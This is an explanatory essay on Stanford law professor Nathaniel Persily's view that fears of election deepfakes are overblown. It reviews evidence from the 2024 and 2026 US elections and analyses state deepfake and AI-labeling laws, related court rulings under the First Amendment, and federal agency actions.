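# Nathaniel Persily on regulating AI-generated election content under the First Amendment

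## Persily's diagnosis of what AI does to elections

Nathaniel Persily is a professor at Stanford Law School who works on American election law and the regulation of technology. He has a law degree from Stanford and a doctorate in political science from Berkeley, co-wrote the casebook *The Law of Democracy*, and has helped draw electoral districts for six states as a special master or court-appointed expert, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's biography, *Nathaniel Persily*. In January 2024 he was director of Stanford's Cyber Policy Center. He has since become co-director of the Stanford Law AI Initiative, according to Stanford Law School's *How Will AI Reshape Politics?* (2026). He also co-edited *The Digitalist Papers* (2024), twelve essays on AI and democracy modeled on *The Federalist Papers*.

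Since about 2023, software that generates text, pictures, speech and video on request has been cheap enough for any campaign, prankster or foreign intelligence service to use. Synthetic media means images, audio, video or text that someone generated or substantially altered with AI, such as a jingle written by a chatbot. A deepfake is synthetic media that realistically shows a person saying or doing something they did not say or do, such as a cloned voice of a candidate conceding a race she is still running. Many American states have responded with bans and labeling laws, which conflict with the First Amendment's protection of political speech. Whether the benefits of those laws justify restricting speech depends partly on how much damage the fakes do, and Persily has long thought the damage is smaller than most people fear.

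### The same goals, with better tools

Persily (2024), in *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem*, his contribution to *The Digitalist Papers*, starts from the maxim that AI amplifies the abilities of all good and bad actors to achieve the goals they have always had. He gives an example of each. Foreign intelligence officials who once lacked staff fluent in the target country's language can now cheaply produce targeted disinformation in it. A challenger with little money can get advertisements, a jingle and a team of artificial "volunteers" to talk with voters, and so compete with a well-funded incumbent. In both cases AI makes something scarce readily available, so a rule against the tool would restrict the challenger as well as the intelligence officials.

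He had already put the idea to state legislators in January 2024. *Democracy and Elections in the Age of AI*, his slides, lists uses for campaigns (writing content, targeting, fundraising, turning out voters) and for election offices (placing polling stations, checking signatures, detecting fraud). He wrote there that banning the use of AI tools for politics is "a fool's errand." He also expressed a good deal of doubt about how AI might affect elections. His answer begins "We don't really know, but probably," and ends with the judgment that technology remains less important than larger social and political forces.

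In the same presentation, Persily compares AI with social media problem by problem. He sees AI manipulation as more of the same, but more precise and less expensive. On privacy, the danger shifts from platforms mining their users' data to AI users, including governments, mining data on whole populations. The disinformation comparison matters most for elections. Social media's problem is amplifying and distributing disinformation, while AI's is generating it. AI makes fakes cheaper to produce, but someone still has to get them in front of voters, so lower production costs change little where production was never the obstacle.

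Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, independently reached much the same view. They wrote in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* that generative AI lowers bad actors' costs but gives them no new capabilities.

Persily then went through the media one at a time, with a cause for concern and a reason for caution for each.

| Medium | Cause for concern | Reason for caution |
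|---|---|---|
| Text | Operatives can flood the public with it | Production cost was not the bottleneck, and existing countermeasures may work |
| Images | Fakes are impossible to detect | Photoshop was already good, yet altered images were not ubiquitous in US campaigns |
| Audio | Fake robocalls and recordings | Existing laws may cover them |
| Video | Persuasive deepfakes | Mainstream media may serve as a check |

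The reassurances in the right-hand column differ in strength. The one about text is an economic claim. The one about images rests on campaigns' past restraint, which could end. For audio and video, Persily relied on institutions and put a question mark after both entries. He had reason for doubt, since another slide describes platforms cutting their trust-and-safety and election teams, moving news out of their feeds and cooperating less with each other on new threats.

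In remarks that Stanford Law School summarized, Persily gave two grounds that would justify real alarm about synthetic media: if it is "uniquely persuasive," or if it can scale and reach an audience that ordinary media cannot.

### Why he fears the panic more than the fakes

One of the 2024 slides is titled "Overreaction as the Greater Danger." Persily warned the legislators that alarm can draw attention to deepfakes that would otherwise have done no harm, and that the greatest risk is the loss of trust in all media, regardless of what any individual lie does. By September he presented this as a finding. In his essay's abstract, he noted that most Americans in recent surveys expected AI disinformation to determine the outcome of the 2024 election, and that thousands of deepfakes about the election already existed, but he wrote that the panic had proved a bigger problem for democracy than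 the images. Stanford HAI's *The Digitalist Papers* (2024), a guide to the volume from the university's AI institute, gives his reason: exaggerating AI's impact may harm democracy more, by reducing trust in all media, than the occasional deepfake does.

He explained the mechanism in a podcast interview after the November 2024 elections, Stanford Engineering's *The future of AI and democracy*. Most of the information people encounter daily is not false, so general suspicion falls mainly on true things. As a hypothetical example, suppose a voter sees 1,000 political clips, ten of them fake, and warnings lead her to reject an extra tenth of everything. She catches one more fake and rejects 99 more true clips. The result would be different if the warnings taught her to tell true from false, and the interviewer, Russ Altman, suggested that a pause for skepticism might be healthy. Persily disagreed.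 He said deep skepticism makes decisions harder, and people respond by retreating into separate circles of trusted sources, until Democrats and Republicans share no authority.

AI also helps liars dismiss true recordings as fake, because people know that fakes exist. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit the liar's dividend. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit was AI-generated. Persily told Altman that in 2024 politicians had disclaimed true material more often than voters had fallen for false material, and he called the effect on people's belief in true things "more pernicious." He gave no count of such denials.

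Experiments support part of this. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2024) showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, followed by hypothetical replies from the politician. Claiming that a report was fake raised support for the politician more than apologizing or staying silent did. But the claim worked against written reports and largely failed against video, and it did not lower general trust in the media. The last result doesn't fit Persily's diagnosis, which puts a loss of trust in all media first among the harms. It doesn't refute him, because a survey experiment can't capture years of accumulated suspicion, but this part of his diagnosis is more conjectural than the rest.

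Both panic and deepfakes contribute to the liar's dividend. A politician's denial is plausible because convincing fakes circulate, and it would still be somewhat plausible if every commentator stayed calm. The liar's dividend is therefore a reason to avoid hype and, to some degree, to want fewer deepfakes.

### The record of 2024

The evidence mostly supports Persily on the narrower question of whether deepfakes deceived voters in 2024. More than four billion people lived through what he called the "world cup of elections," and he told Altman that he had seen few pieces of synthetic media, among millions, that had any impact. He said much the same a year later at a seminar of Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law. According to the center's *Election Administration, 2024 to 2026*, deepfakes had appeared largely as satire, with little evidence of voter confusion.

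The most systematic check came from Kapoor and Narayanan in December 2024. They reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in 39. For the deceptive cases, they estimated that making similar content without AI, for example by hiring an image editor or a voice actor, would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. This supports the first entry in Persily's table and extends it beyond text. However, the database includes only cases that reporters noticed, so it may miss clips that spread only through private messages, and neither intent nor cost shows whether the content affected votes.

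Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that forecasters had overestimated AI's effect on elections and that structural threats to democracy matter more. AI researchers had shared the public's alarm. In a large survey of them that Simon and Altay cite, 86 percent were seriously concerned that AI would help falsehoods spread, and 79 percent were seriously concerned that it would be used to manipulate public opinion.

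None of this research could detect a very small effect, and by Persily's own figure, about 230,000 votes in the key swing states decided the 2024 presidential race. The research found no sign that deepfakes decided an election, but it doesn't establish that they changed no votes.

### The 2026 midterms

By October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project said its figure was almost certainly too low. Not all of these advertisements are deepfakes, but some deepfakes came from central party organizations. The Republicans' Senate campaign committee, for example, ran one in which James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, appears to call radicalized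 white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. Talarico never filmed it, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026).

Persily was cautious about images because American campaigns had Photoshop and mostly refrained from using it. That reason has held up poorly, since a national party committee did not show the same restraint with generative video.

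Yet Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the cycle, won. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that Republican strategists, after their party's heavy losses, thought campaigns were still learning to use the technology. Talarico's win is consistent with Persily's view but is weak evidence for it, because Republicans lost up and down the ballot and one victory in such a year can't show how he would have done without the deepfakes.

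The evidence against Persily comes from outside candidate advertisements. During California's June primary, someone used AI to alter public footage of ballot counting in Los Angeles County to support claims of fraud. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, cite the county registrar for this and add that election officials now worry less about a fake candidate ad than about fake evidence for whatever conspiracy theory is spreading on election night. Such a clip can do harm without changing any votes, by making people less willing to accept the count. A study that looks only for changed votes would miss that harm.

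A second episode is harder to fit into Persily's scheme because AI did the distributing, a job his comparison assigns to social media. On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video accusing Talarico of misconduct appeared online. It was probably AI-generated and had links to Russia. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its false claims to users, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. In a survey of voters that Xinhua reported, one in five planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and about twice as many had already received election details through an AI search summary, though only 1 percent considered AI their most credible source. Persily's 2024 slides do address chatbots, advising limits on their use for critical information such as polling places. But reach was one of his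 two grounds for alarm about AI, and a fake may reach an audience without going viral if people ask a chatbot what to believe about a candidate.

The foreign operation in his essay's opening example also has a close match. In October 2026, OpenAI reported stopping Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 fabricated stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a researcher who said legitimate outlets were running the stories. As the maxim predicts, the operatives pursued an old goal with new fluency. OpenAI's detection supports his remark that countermeasures against text may work, but the editors' decision to run the stories is evidence against relying on the press as a check.

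Persily's view has changed mostly in emphasis. In the December 2025 seminar, he counted AI disinformation among the threats that had not materialized. For 2026, he warned about problems with running elections: bomb threats against polling places, disputes over voter rolls and overseas ballots, slow counts, and federal demands for state voter data. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, which reports on a researchers' meeting held days before the midterms, likewise stress election officials' need for more money and expertise and better coordination with AI companies.

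Meanwhile, Persily's academic work has widened. He and Joshua Tucker of New York University led an American Political Science Association task force whose report, released in draft in May 2026, brings together more than 50 scholars. The editors express "anxiety and excitement" about AI, and the report's *Introduction* (2026) draws out themes from several chapters, including the unprecedented power of a few AI corporations and the opacity of their models. Persily's view of deepfakes has changed little. In September 2026, when the Talarico fakes were already circulating, he told Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, that AI exacerbates Americans' loss of faith in elite institutions. This fits his maxim, since "exacerbates" implies that the distrust was there before AI.

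## State deepfake laws and the First Amendment

Persily's low estimate of the damage deepfakes do weakens the legal case for restricting them. A state that restricts political speech because of its content must convince a court that the problem is real and that no milder measure would solve it, and the record of 2024 makes that harder. Even so, 31 states had enacted election deepfake laws by Election Day 2026, according to Powers Gardner and Cleland, and federal judges had already ruled against the laws in California and Montana.

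### Which lies a state may punish

Speech about candidates and public policy has the strongest protection the First Amendment offers, and that protection covers many lies. The leading case is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, which he had never won. Congress had made that lie a crime, but six of the nine justices voted to strike down the law. Four of them held that falsity alone does not take speech outside the First Amendment, and that the government had not shown why true speech could not answer the lie. Justices Breyer and Kagan applied a more lenient test, under which a narrower law against harmful lies might survive. Because no majority adopted the stricter test, defenders of deepfake laws can argue for the more lenient one. But Breyer also warned that prosecuting lies is especially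 dangerous in politics.

Some lies remain punishable because of the harm they do. Pearlstein (2022), in *Democracy Harms and the First Amendment*, lists defamation, commercial deception, perjury and lies to government officials. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice," meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Someone who fabricates a confession knows it is false and so meets this standard. Fraud is also punishable, though it usually requires a victim who gave up money or property because of the lie. Lies about voting procedure are the easiest election lies to punish. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may forbid messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A state could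 therefore punish someone for using a cloned voice to give the wrong election date much more easily than for using one to misstate a candidate's tax policy.

For other political lies, the outcome depends heavily on which test the court applies. A law that singles out speech by its content faces strict scrutiny, which requires the state to have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. According to FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group, the state must show that the harm is real and serious enough to justify acting, that no remedy short of limiting speech would work, and that the law reaches no further than it needs to. Laws occasionally survive strict scrutiny, as in *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), when the Supreme Court let Tennessee ban campaigning close to polling places.

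Courts review campaign disclosure rules under exacting scrutiny, which requires a substantial relation between the rule and a sufficiently important government interest. The Supreme Court applied this test in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) and *Citizens United* (2010) and upheld rules that make political spenders identify themselves, because such rules don't stop anyone from speaking. Since 2021 it has also required disclosure rules to be narrowly tailored.

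Courts have not settled whether an AI label counts as campaign disclosure. "Paid for by" identifies the speaker, but a label such as "this video was made with AI" is a statement about the message that the speaker may not want to make. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court treated a California law that forced clinics to post a notice about state services as a content-based regulation of speech. The Court is more tolerant of required factual disclosures in commercial advertising, but a campaign advertisement is political speech.

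### What Persily has said about the limits

Persily teaches First Amendment law, and some of his most detailed remarks on online speech predate current AI software. Persily (2019), in *The Internet's Challenge to Democracy*, places the United States among the countries that protect speech most. He wrote that courts would strike down almost all of the major platforms' content rules if the government enacted them. YouTube's hate-speech rule, for example, would be far too broad as a law.

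He also said that all societies ban some speech, including threats, blackmail, fraud and libel, and that a crime committed through speech is still a crime online. He cited *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media but recognized that the First Amendment does not protect specific criminal acts carried out through speech.

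Persily has said more about anonymity than about any other First Amendment question that AI raises. On the Stanford Engineering podcast, he pointed out that the Constitution protects anonymous speech and that *The Federalist Papers* appeared under the name "Publius." He said AI makes it harder to tell whether a speaker is a person or a machine, and people judge a claim partly by who makes it. He had gone further in 2019, when he saw no support for the strong version of the marketplace of ideas, in which truth wins no matter who is speaking, in the case of anonymous online speech. He still thought anonymity might deserve protection in most circumstances.

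Persily cited *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. Requiring an AI label is easier to reconcile with that case than requiring a name, since the label tells viewers how a video was made but leaves its maker anonymous.

Persily observed that because elections happen on a fixed date, a lie timed for the last days can reach a national audience before anyone rebuts it, and the correction rarely reaches the same people. This bears on the idea that true speech can answer false speech, but he was describing a danger of fast communication and did not tie the point to a constitutional test.

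Neither the podcast nor Persily's 2024 slides for legislators mention *Alvarez*, a level of scrutiny or any particular state's deepfake law. His advice that banning AI tools for politics is "a fool's errand" was about practicality, so it doesn't show whether he thinks a ban on deceptive deepfakes would be constitutional.

### What the states enacted

States began legislating in 2019, after a manipulated video made Nancy Pelosi appear drunk. California allowed manipulated media if it was labeled. Texas made it a misdemeanor to create and distribute a deepfake video within 30 days of an election to influence the result, with no exception for labeled videos. By the end of 2024, 20 states had election deepfake laws, and only two prohibited deepfakes even with a label, according to *Political Deepfakes and Elections*, from the Free Speech Center at MTSU. Those two were Texas and Minnesota. Montana's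 2025 law requires disclosure.

Most of the laws rely on civil penalties, though Texas and Minnesota add criminal ones, according to Reason's *Deepfake Crackdowns Threaten Free Speech*. Most also exempt satire, parody and news coverage. Littau, a journalism professor at Lehigh University who has studied these statutes, notes that the First Amendment already protected those uses. There is little enforcement to judge the laws by. The Free Speech Center at MTSU found fewer than 200 reported cases of political deepfakes in 2024 and no criminal prosecutions.

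### California's two defeats

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a satirist, posted a mock campaign video with an AI-generated imitation of Kamala Harris's voice and labeled it a parody. Elon Musk reposted it without the label, and it drew more than 129 million views. California's legislature then passed three laws. AB 2839 let people sue those who made or reposted "materially deceptive" election content, AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label election deepfakes, and AB 2355 required disclosure. Kohls sued over AB 2839 on the day the governor signed it.

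In the first round of *Kohls v. Bonta*, California relied on the room *Alvarez* had left for regulating lies. It defended AB 2839 as a restriction on knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm, with a safe harbor for labeled parody. Judge John Mendez rejected this argument in October 2024 and blocked most of the law, writing that it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel." He cited *Sullivan* to say that even deliberate lies about the government are protected. He read *Sullivan* more broadly than he needed to. The decision protects criticism of government as such, but it also lets an individual official recover damages for a deliberate lie about him, and many deepfakes are lies about one person.

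Mendez had a stronger argument about the law's breadth. He objected that the label California required for parody was so large that it would fill the whole screen of a video like Kohls's. He left in place a requirement for spoken disclaimers in audio deepfakes, so he did not consider every compelled label unconstitutional.

The judge issued his final ruling on AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta* on August 29, 2025. He held that the law discriminated by content and so had to pass strict scrutiny, which it failed. It also discriminated by viewpoint, because it covered content likely to harm a candidate's prospects but not flattering fakes. Any recipient of the content could sue, so a candidate's supporters could use the law against critics. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, says on its *Kohls v. Bonta* page that the judge faulted California for turning to censorship without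 first relying on counter-speech. His injunction protects the plaintiffs.

AB 2655 failed for a different reason. On August 5, 2025, Mendez held that California's removal duty was overridden by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. The Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025) treats this as a constitutional defeat too, but Legal Newsline reported that Mendez did not decide the First Amendment arguments. The ruling covered only two platforms, though California then agreed not to enforce the law against any provider that Section 230 protects. Congress could amend Section 230 to permit such duties, but this case did not settle whether they would then survive the First Amendment.

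### Montana's labeling rule

California's laws were unusually broad, so their defeat might have had little bearing on a rule that only required labels. First Amendment Watch's *Does the First Amendment Protect Political Deepfakes?* describes research by Littau and Daxton Stewart, a lawyer and journalism professor, who found that protection for false political speech may rule out most measures that go beyond mandatory disclaimers. A Montana case has since cast doubt on mandatory disclaimers too.

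*Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads* (Ambarian, 2026) explains that Montana's law required disclosures on deepfake campaign materials. A political committee, Accountability in State Government, sent flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, and the state's Commissioner of Political Practices wrote to tell the committee he was investigating. The committee and its treasurer, a former Republican legislator named Dan Bartel, sued.

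On September 16, 2026, Judge Susan Watters found that the challengers to Montana's deepfake law would probably win. She accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest. But she held that the law restricted speech by content and viewpoint, so she applied strict scrutiny and found it too broad, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. The viewpoint problem resembles the one in California's law. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reports that Montana required disclaimers only on negative advertisements.

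This is a preliminary order from one trial judge, and part of her reasoning wouldn't apply to a rule that covered both flattering and unflattering fakes. Still, the order shows that calling a law a disclosure rule doesn't guarantee exacting scrutiny.

Watters limited her order to the plaintiffs, citing *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court restricted injunctions that protect people who have not sued, so Montana can still enforce the law against everyone else. Other speakers who want protection may have to bring a new case, which helps explain how 31 states can have such laws while judges keep ruling against them.

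### Minnesota and Texas

Minnesota's 2023 law looks more vulnerable than Montana's because it is a prohibition with criminal penalties and allows injunctions against anyone "reasonably believed to be about to violate" it. Such an injunction is a prior restraint, an order that blocks speech in advance, and courts rarely permit one. Littau thinks such pre-election orders are unlikely to survive a challenge. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota applied strict scrutiny and struck down an older state law against false claims about ballot questions.

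Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator, asked for a preliminary injunction against Minnesota's law, but Judge Laura Provinzino denied it in January 2025 without deciding whether the law was constitutional. She ruled that Kohls had no standing because the statute did not cover his labeled parodies, and that Franson had waited too long to claim an emergency. X Corp., Musk's social media company, filed its own challenge that April.

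The case is better known because Jeff Hancock, a Stanford expert on online deception, cited articles invented by ChatGPT in a declaration for the state. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Frank Bednarz, argued that by exposing the error, his side had shown that true speech is the best remedy for false speech. But opposing lawyers have weeks to check a court filing and a strong motive to do so, while voters who see a video a few days before an election may have neither the time nor the motive to check it.

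The Texas ruling most relevant to the state's deepfake ban is *Ex parte Stafford*, which concerned a separate offense in the same section of the election code, misrepresenting the source of a campaign communication. An appeals court in Dallas held that the provision creating that offense failed strict scrutiny, and the state's highest criminal court agreed in 2024. The decision did not strike down the deepfake ban, but a defendant charged under the ban would cite it.

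### One video under three kinds of law

Suppose that 20 days before an election, an anonymous account posts a realistic fake video of a candidate for state treasurer confessing that she took a bribe.

The video falls inside the 30-day window of a prohibition like Texas's. Prosecutors would have to identify the poster and prove an intent to deceive and to influence the election. A small label would not exempt the video, though the defense might use it to argue that the poster did not mean to deceive anyone. A trial would almost certainly come after the vote, so the law can deter or punish but can't do much about this video. The state would have a strong constitutional defense of the law on these facts, because the video is probably defamatory anyway. But a challenger can point to everything else the ban covers, including fakes that damage nobody's reputation.

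Under a disclosure rule, the poster may publish the same confession with a notice that it is AI-generated. A poster who wants to deceive will leave the notice off, and the state will again have to find an anonymous speaker. The rule is more useful against campaigns and registered committees, which the state can easily identify and which have a reason to obey. Its survival in court depends on whether judges follow the campaign-disclosure cases or the reasoning in Watters.

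A platform removal duty would help the candidate most. Under AB 2655, she could have reported the video without anyone having to find the poster first, and the platform would have had 72 hours to act. If she had reported it the next day, the platform would have removed it with 16 days left.

But suppose the video is real and she did take the bribe. She could file the same report. A platform that faces lawsuits only for leaving fakes up has good reason to remove anything doubtful, so the law would give her a quick way to exploit the liar's dividend. Persily noticed in 2019 that governments like to hand platforms these politically sensitive decisions, which also lets politicians blame the platforms for the results. In any case, Section 230 now blocks the duty to remove fakes.

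She could also sue the poster for defamation, even without a deepfake law. She would have a good claim, but a judgment would take far longer than 20 days, and courts rarely order speech removed before finding it unlawful.

### Could a narrower ban survive?

Some scholars think a better-drafted prohibition would survive First Amendment review. Loewenstein (2024) argues in *Make America Fake Again?* that a federal ban on deepfakes of candidates in political advertisements would be constitutional if narrowed. Pearlstein argues more broadly that the government may regulate lies that harm the structure of constitutional democracy, just as it already punishes perjury for harming the courts. On that reasoning, the fake confession injures voters as well as the candidate.

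A ban built on these arguments might cover only realistic fabrications of a candidate's words or acts that are knowingly false, meant to deceive, and made in the last weeks of a campaign. It would treat fakes that help a candidate the same as fakes that harm one, and it would exempt parody without requiring a giant label. Persily's observation about timing supports such a ban, because counter-speech is weakest in those weeks.

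Civil libertarians first reply that legislatures don't write such laws. FIRE found bills that define deepfakes to include content made without AI, or content that depicts no identifiable person. Powers Gardner and Cleland think the problem is defining the technology at all. A liar can get around a narrow definition by switching tools, while a broad one covers ordinary photo editing. They would instead punish narrow kinds of deception, whatever tool was used.

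Their other objection is that officials would use even a careful law against critics, and Montana offers some evidence of this. Adding a pride flag to a photograph is crude political commentary that few readers would mistake for a real admission, yet three candidates used the law to start an investigation of the people who did it. The commissioner later said he would dismiss the complaints, but by then the committee had received official letters with deadlines in the middle of a primary season. It also feared prosecution over its general-election advertising, according to *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026).

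The two sides are closer on the fake confession than this suggests, since most civil libertarians accept defamation law. They disagree about what a special ban would add. If it covers only knowing, damaging fabrications about a real person, it largely repeats defamation law and adds criminal penalties. Its main advantage would be speed, but stopping the video before the election would require a court to order it removed before a full trial. Such an order is a prior restraint, the part of Minnesota's law that courts are least likely to accept.

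## Disclosure rules for political advertisements and cloned voices

Persily gave his clearest endorsement of election rules for AI on the Stanford Engineering podcast, where he told Altman that regulating AI in political advertisements "seems like low hanging fruit." He also thought it sensible to have "other kinds of disclosure regulations" to keep cloned voices from deceiving people. The word "other" suggests he had labels in mind for advertisements too, rather than bans.

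Persily had been less confident in January 2024, when he advised legislators in his slides to encourage watermarks and disclosure but added that both are "technically difficult" and might not make a difference "at the speed necessary." He was referring to AI content in general, including clips whose maker nobody can identify. Advertisements are easier to label because a campaign knows whether it used AI, so nobody has to detect it, and the campaign can add the label before the advertisement runs.

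### How California's labeling rule works

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2355* (2024) is a disclosure rule for committees, the legal term for campaigns, parties and other groups that raise or spend money on elections. A committee must label an advertisement that it creates, originally publishes or originally distributes. A voter who reposts the advertisement does not have to label it. Judge Mendez's rulings on California's 2024 laws did not concern AB 2355.

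The duty applies to any image, recording or video made entirely with AI that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic one. It also applies to real media that AI has altered so much that a reasonable person would understand it in a fundamentally different way. Cropping, resizing, color edits and cosmetic adjustments don't count. A cartoon of a candidate as a vampire therefore needs no label, but a realistic AI picture of a rally that never happened does. The rule is the same whether the picture flatters or attacks anyone, so AB 2355 avoids the viewpoint problem that hurt California's other law and Montana's. However, it is still unsettled which constitutional test applies to AI labels.

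The label must read "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence." In an outside group's video ad, it must appear with the names of the group's funders in a black band at the bottom of the screen. It must stay there for at least five seconds if the ad is 30 seconds or less, and at least ten seconds if the ad is longer. On the radio, someone must read the label aloud in the same tone as the rest of the ad. The state's Fair Political Practices Commission can seek either a court order requiring the label or a fine of up to $5,000 per violation, but a violation is not a misdemeanor.

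According to the Wesleyan Media Project's October count, spending averaged more than $600,000 per AI-made political advertisement. If one advertisement counts as one violation, the maximum fine would be less than 1 percent of that.

Anonymous posters and foreign operatives will ignore the rule, and it also leaves out a lot of other content. AB 2355 exempts social media advertisements that cost nothing except paid staff time, unless the account exists only for political advertising. AI has made it easy for a staff member to produce a realistic fake with a free tool, and the exemption apparently lets them post it from a candidate's regular account without a label. The rule also does not cover content that isn't committee advertising, such as the altered footage of ballot counting in Los Angeles and the Russia-linked video about Talarico. A rule like California's is much better suited to the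 deepfake of Talarico that the Republicans' Senate committee made.

### Do campaigns label?

Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, searched the websites, emails and X posts of 12,977 candidates from 2023 to 2025. Their software flagged 7.6 percent of text samples and 6.1 percent of images as AI-made. They then manually checked 505 X posts with flagged images and found no disclosure from the candidate or the platform on any of them. Only one of the campaign websites carried an AI disclaimer.

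This probably isn't mass disobedience. Most state laws cover only "materially deceptive" content in the weeks before an election, so many of these images needed no label. Some may not have been made with AI. When the researchers tested their image detector on 340 pictures, half of them AI-made, it wrongly flagged about one in ten of the real ones, or 5.2 percent of the whole set. That error rate could account for most or all of the 6.1 percent.

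Gueorguieva and colleagues also compared candidates before and after their states' laws took effect. They found no overall link between the laws and the amount of AI content, though federal candidates used slightly less under regulation. Disclosure rules don't aim to reduce AI use, so this result is weak evidence of whether they work. The missing labels are more relevant. A regulator that has to rely on a detector this unreliable will struggle to tell a violation from an ordinary photograph.

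### What federal agencies and Congress have done

Federal law requires many political advertisements to name their sponsor, but as of September 2024 no federal statute or regulation required them to mention AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024).

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, has one relevant power, which is to enforce a ban on certain kinds of impersonation. Candidates and their agents may not pretend to speak for another candidate or party in a damaging way, and nobody may pretend to represent a candidate or party to raise money. The advocacy group Public Citizen asked the agency for a rule applying this ban to deceptive AI content. After receiving more than 2,000 comments, the commissioners voted on September 19, 2024, not to write one. The FEC's *Commission approves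 Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that they instead interpreted the ban as "technology neutral," so it covers AI just as it covers forged signatures. This interpretation passed 5–1 and lacks the force of law, according to the American Association of Political Consultants' *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*. Commissioners Lindenbaum and Broussard welcomed it but called it "a small piece of the puzzle" in their *Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. § 30124*.

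The interpretation requires no labels, and it leaves out many of the advertisements that worry people. It does not cover a super PAC, a group that may spend without limit as long as it stays independent of candidates, that fabricates a candidate's words without asking for money, because the group is neither a candidate's agent nor a fraudulent fundraiser. In a court filing, the FEC (2026) said it had lacked a quorum since May 1, 2025, and that two nominations were still pending on April 24, 2026. Without a quorum, the agency cannot issue rules or enforce the law, as the Congressional Research Service explains, although the Justice Department can still prosecute crimes.

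The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephones, proposed in July 2024 that broadcasters announce on air when a political advertisement contains AI-generated content. The chair of the Federal Election Commission objected that the rule would intrude on his agency's authority. According to Ramer, in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, the FCC was still developing AI rules when Trump won the presidency and then showed signs of moving toward looser regulation.

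Three Senate bills took different approaches:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Prohibit materially deceptive AI-generated audio or visuals of federal candidates meant to influence an election or raise money, and let candidates sue |
| AI Transparency in Elections Act | Require disclaimers on certain political advertisements made with AI |
| Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act | Have the federal Election Assistance Commission write voluntary guidelines for election offices on AI's uses and risks |

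A Senate committee approved all three in May 2024, but that Congress passed none of them. Senators reintroduced the prohibition in 2025. In October 2026 Representative Shontel Brown proposed another disclosure rule that would require altered audio or video of a candidate to carry either a written disclaimer or an "AI" symbol resembling the copyright sign. The disclosure bills come closest to what Persily described on the podcast, though he did not name any bill there.

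### The New Hampshire robocall

Persily's January 2024 slides listed fake robocalls as a cause for concern but offered the reassurance that "existing laws regulate (?)." Less than two weeks later, a political consultant named Steve Kramer arranged fake robocalls that gave the courts a chance to decide whether existing laws applied.

On January 21, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, a calling company working for Kramer placed 9,581 calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice. The message called Republican efforts to influence the primary "a bunch of malarkey" and told Democrats to save their vote for November. Kramer wrote the script, and a New Orleans magician made the recording for $150. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer also chose the phone number recipients would see. It belonged to a former state Democratic chair who was helping run the write-in campaign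 for Biden.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids sending false caller information with intent to defraud or cause harm. A violation doesn't depend on what the caller says, so the fine was for the false number rather than the cloned voice. Kramer told the Associated Press that he wouldn't pay. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, settled for $1 million. The FCC separately ruled on February 8, 2024, that AI-cloned voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which generally requires consent for calls that use artificial voices. Labeling a cloned voice does not replace that consent.

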